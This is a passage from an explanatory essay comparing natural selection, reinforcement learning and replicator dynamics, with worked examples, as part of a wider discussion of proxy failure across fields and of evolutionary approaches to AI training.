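Here θ is the traits or parameters that change, and f is the force that pushes them towards better performance. M rescales that push. In natural selection, for example, a population changes little in a direction in which its members hardly vary. The term b is bias, which includes momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Natural selection, Bayesian updating and common methods of training neural networks are special cases of this equation.

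Frank says that this formula is "not an empirical hypothesis", since it only divides change into parts. The Price equation is likewise true whether or not tails are a good measure of dead rats. It describes what happened to the average, but can't predict the covariance next month. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) builds on similar equations and links them to the Price equation, Bayesian updating and reinforcement learning. It also concludes that none of these links "supplies missing empirical or asymptotic content", meaning facts about the world or about long-run behaviour.

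*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) argues that many results in evolutionary theory now correspond to standard results in statistics, machine learning and control theory. This shared mathematics could save researchers work, but they would still have to show that a particular system meets the assumptions behind each result.

### When learning behaves like evolution

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, prove a more specific link. Their learner chooses actions at random, and each action becomes more likely after the learner chooses it, by an amount that depends on its payoff. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the learner's probabilities follow *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of how strategies spread in an evolving population:

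rate of change of p = p × (payoff − average payoff)

Here p is an action's probability, or a strategy's share of the population.

Suppose action A pays 0.8, action B pays 0.4, and the learner chooses each half the time. The average payoff is 0.6, so the formula gives A a growth rate of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Suppose also that each choice raises the chosen action's probability by 0.1 × its payoff × the gap between its probability and 1. Choosing A then raises A's probability by 0.04, and choosing B lowers it by 0.02. On average, A's probability rises by 0.01 per choice, which is a tenth of the formula's growth rate because the learning rule multiplies each change by 0.1.

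This match holds for averages over small steps. With larger steps, a learner that happens to choose B several times early on may settle on it permanently. Ianni (2011) notes that players who learn in this way won't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), even when one would expect them to. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, found that a broad class of learning rules shares several properties of replicator dynamics, such as eliminating strategies that are always worse than another. Some methods of training AI models by reinforcement also take the replicator form, according to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*.

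These results partly answer Bartlett's objection that intentional choice, unlike natural selection, can take future benefits into account. John and colleagues reply that they meant only that the two are functionally equivalent. This is a good defence for simple reinforcement, since the learner has no more foresight than natural selection.

Planning is different because it lets someone forgo rewards now to get a larger one later. Mihnea Moldoveanu's commentary describes a salesperson who earns 10 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the next million and 20 per cent above that. Spreading $4 million of sales evenly over the year earns $400,000 in commission. Closing them all in one quarter earns $650,000, but the salesperson must go three quarters without commission.

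Replicator dynamics also leave out important parts of proxy failure. The payoff in the formula corresponds to the proxy, and no term represents the goal or a regulator that notices gaming and changes the payoffs. A strategy with a share of zero also stays at zero, so the formula can't explain how rat farming began in Hanoi. The mathematics supports the claim that selection and reinforcement raise a proxy in similar ways, but whether the proxy then diverges from the goal depends on facts about each system.

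### Predictions that carry between fields

Dopamine research provides an example of a successful transfer between fields. Temporal-difference learning came from computer science and matched recordings from animals' neurons. It was also precise enough for an experiment to contradict Redish's prediction about blocking. But this transfer took place decades before the 2024 article, so the article did not contribute to it.

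The unified theory doesn't yet seem to have had a comparable success, in which someone used it to derive a prediction from one field and confirmed it in another. McCoy and Haig's prediction about mothers' hormone receptors is testable, but the same prediction follows from a simple conflict between mothers and embryos. Confirming it therefore wouldn't show that their comparison with students' grades was necessary.

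A better candidate is John and colleagues' hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, since it applies to every field. To test it, researchers would need to measure complexity without looking at the failures, perhaps by listing the ways to raise each proxy, and then compare systems with similar stakes.

Recent work that applies evolutionary ideas to AI starts from the mathematics of selection rather than from the theory's four terms. Examples from 2026 include the research on hitchhiking traits and van der Weij and colleagues' framework. If experiments confirm that framework's prediction about varied training, they will show that treating training as a form of selection can produce new knowledge about AI, but not that embryos and salespeople follow the same law. Showing that would require a relationship measured in one field, such as the ratio between Harris's speeds,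 to predict which proxies fail in another.
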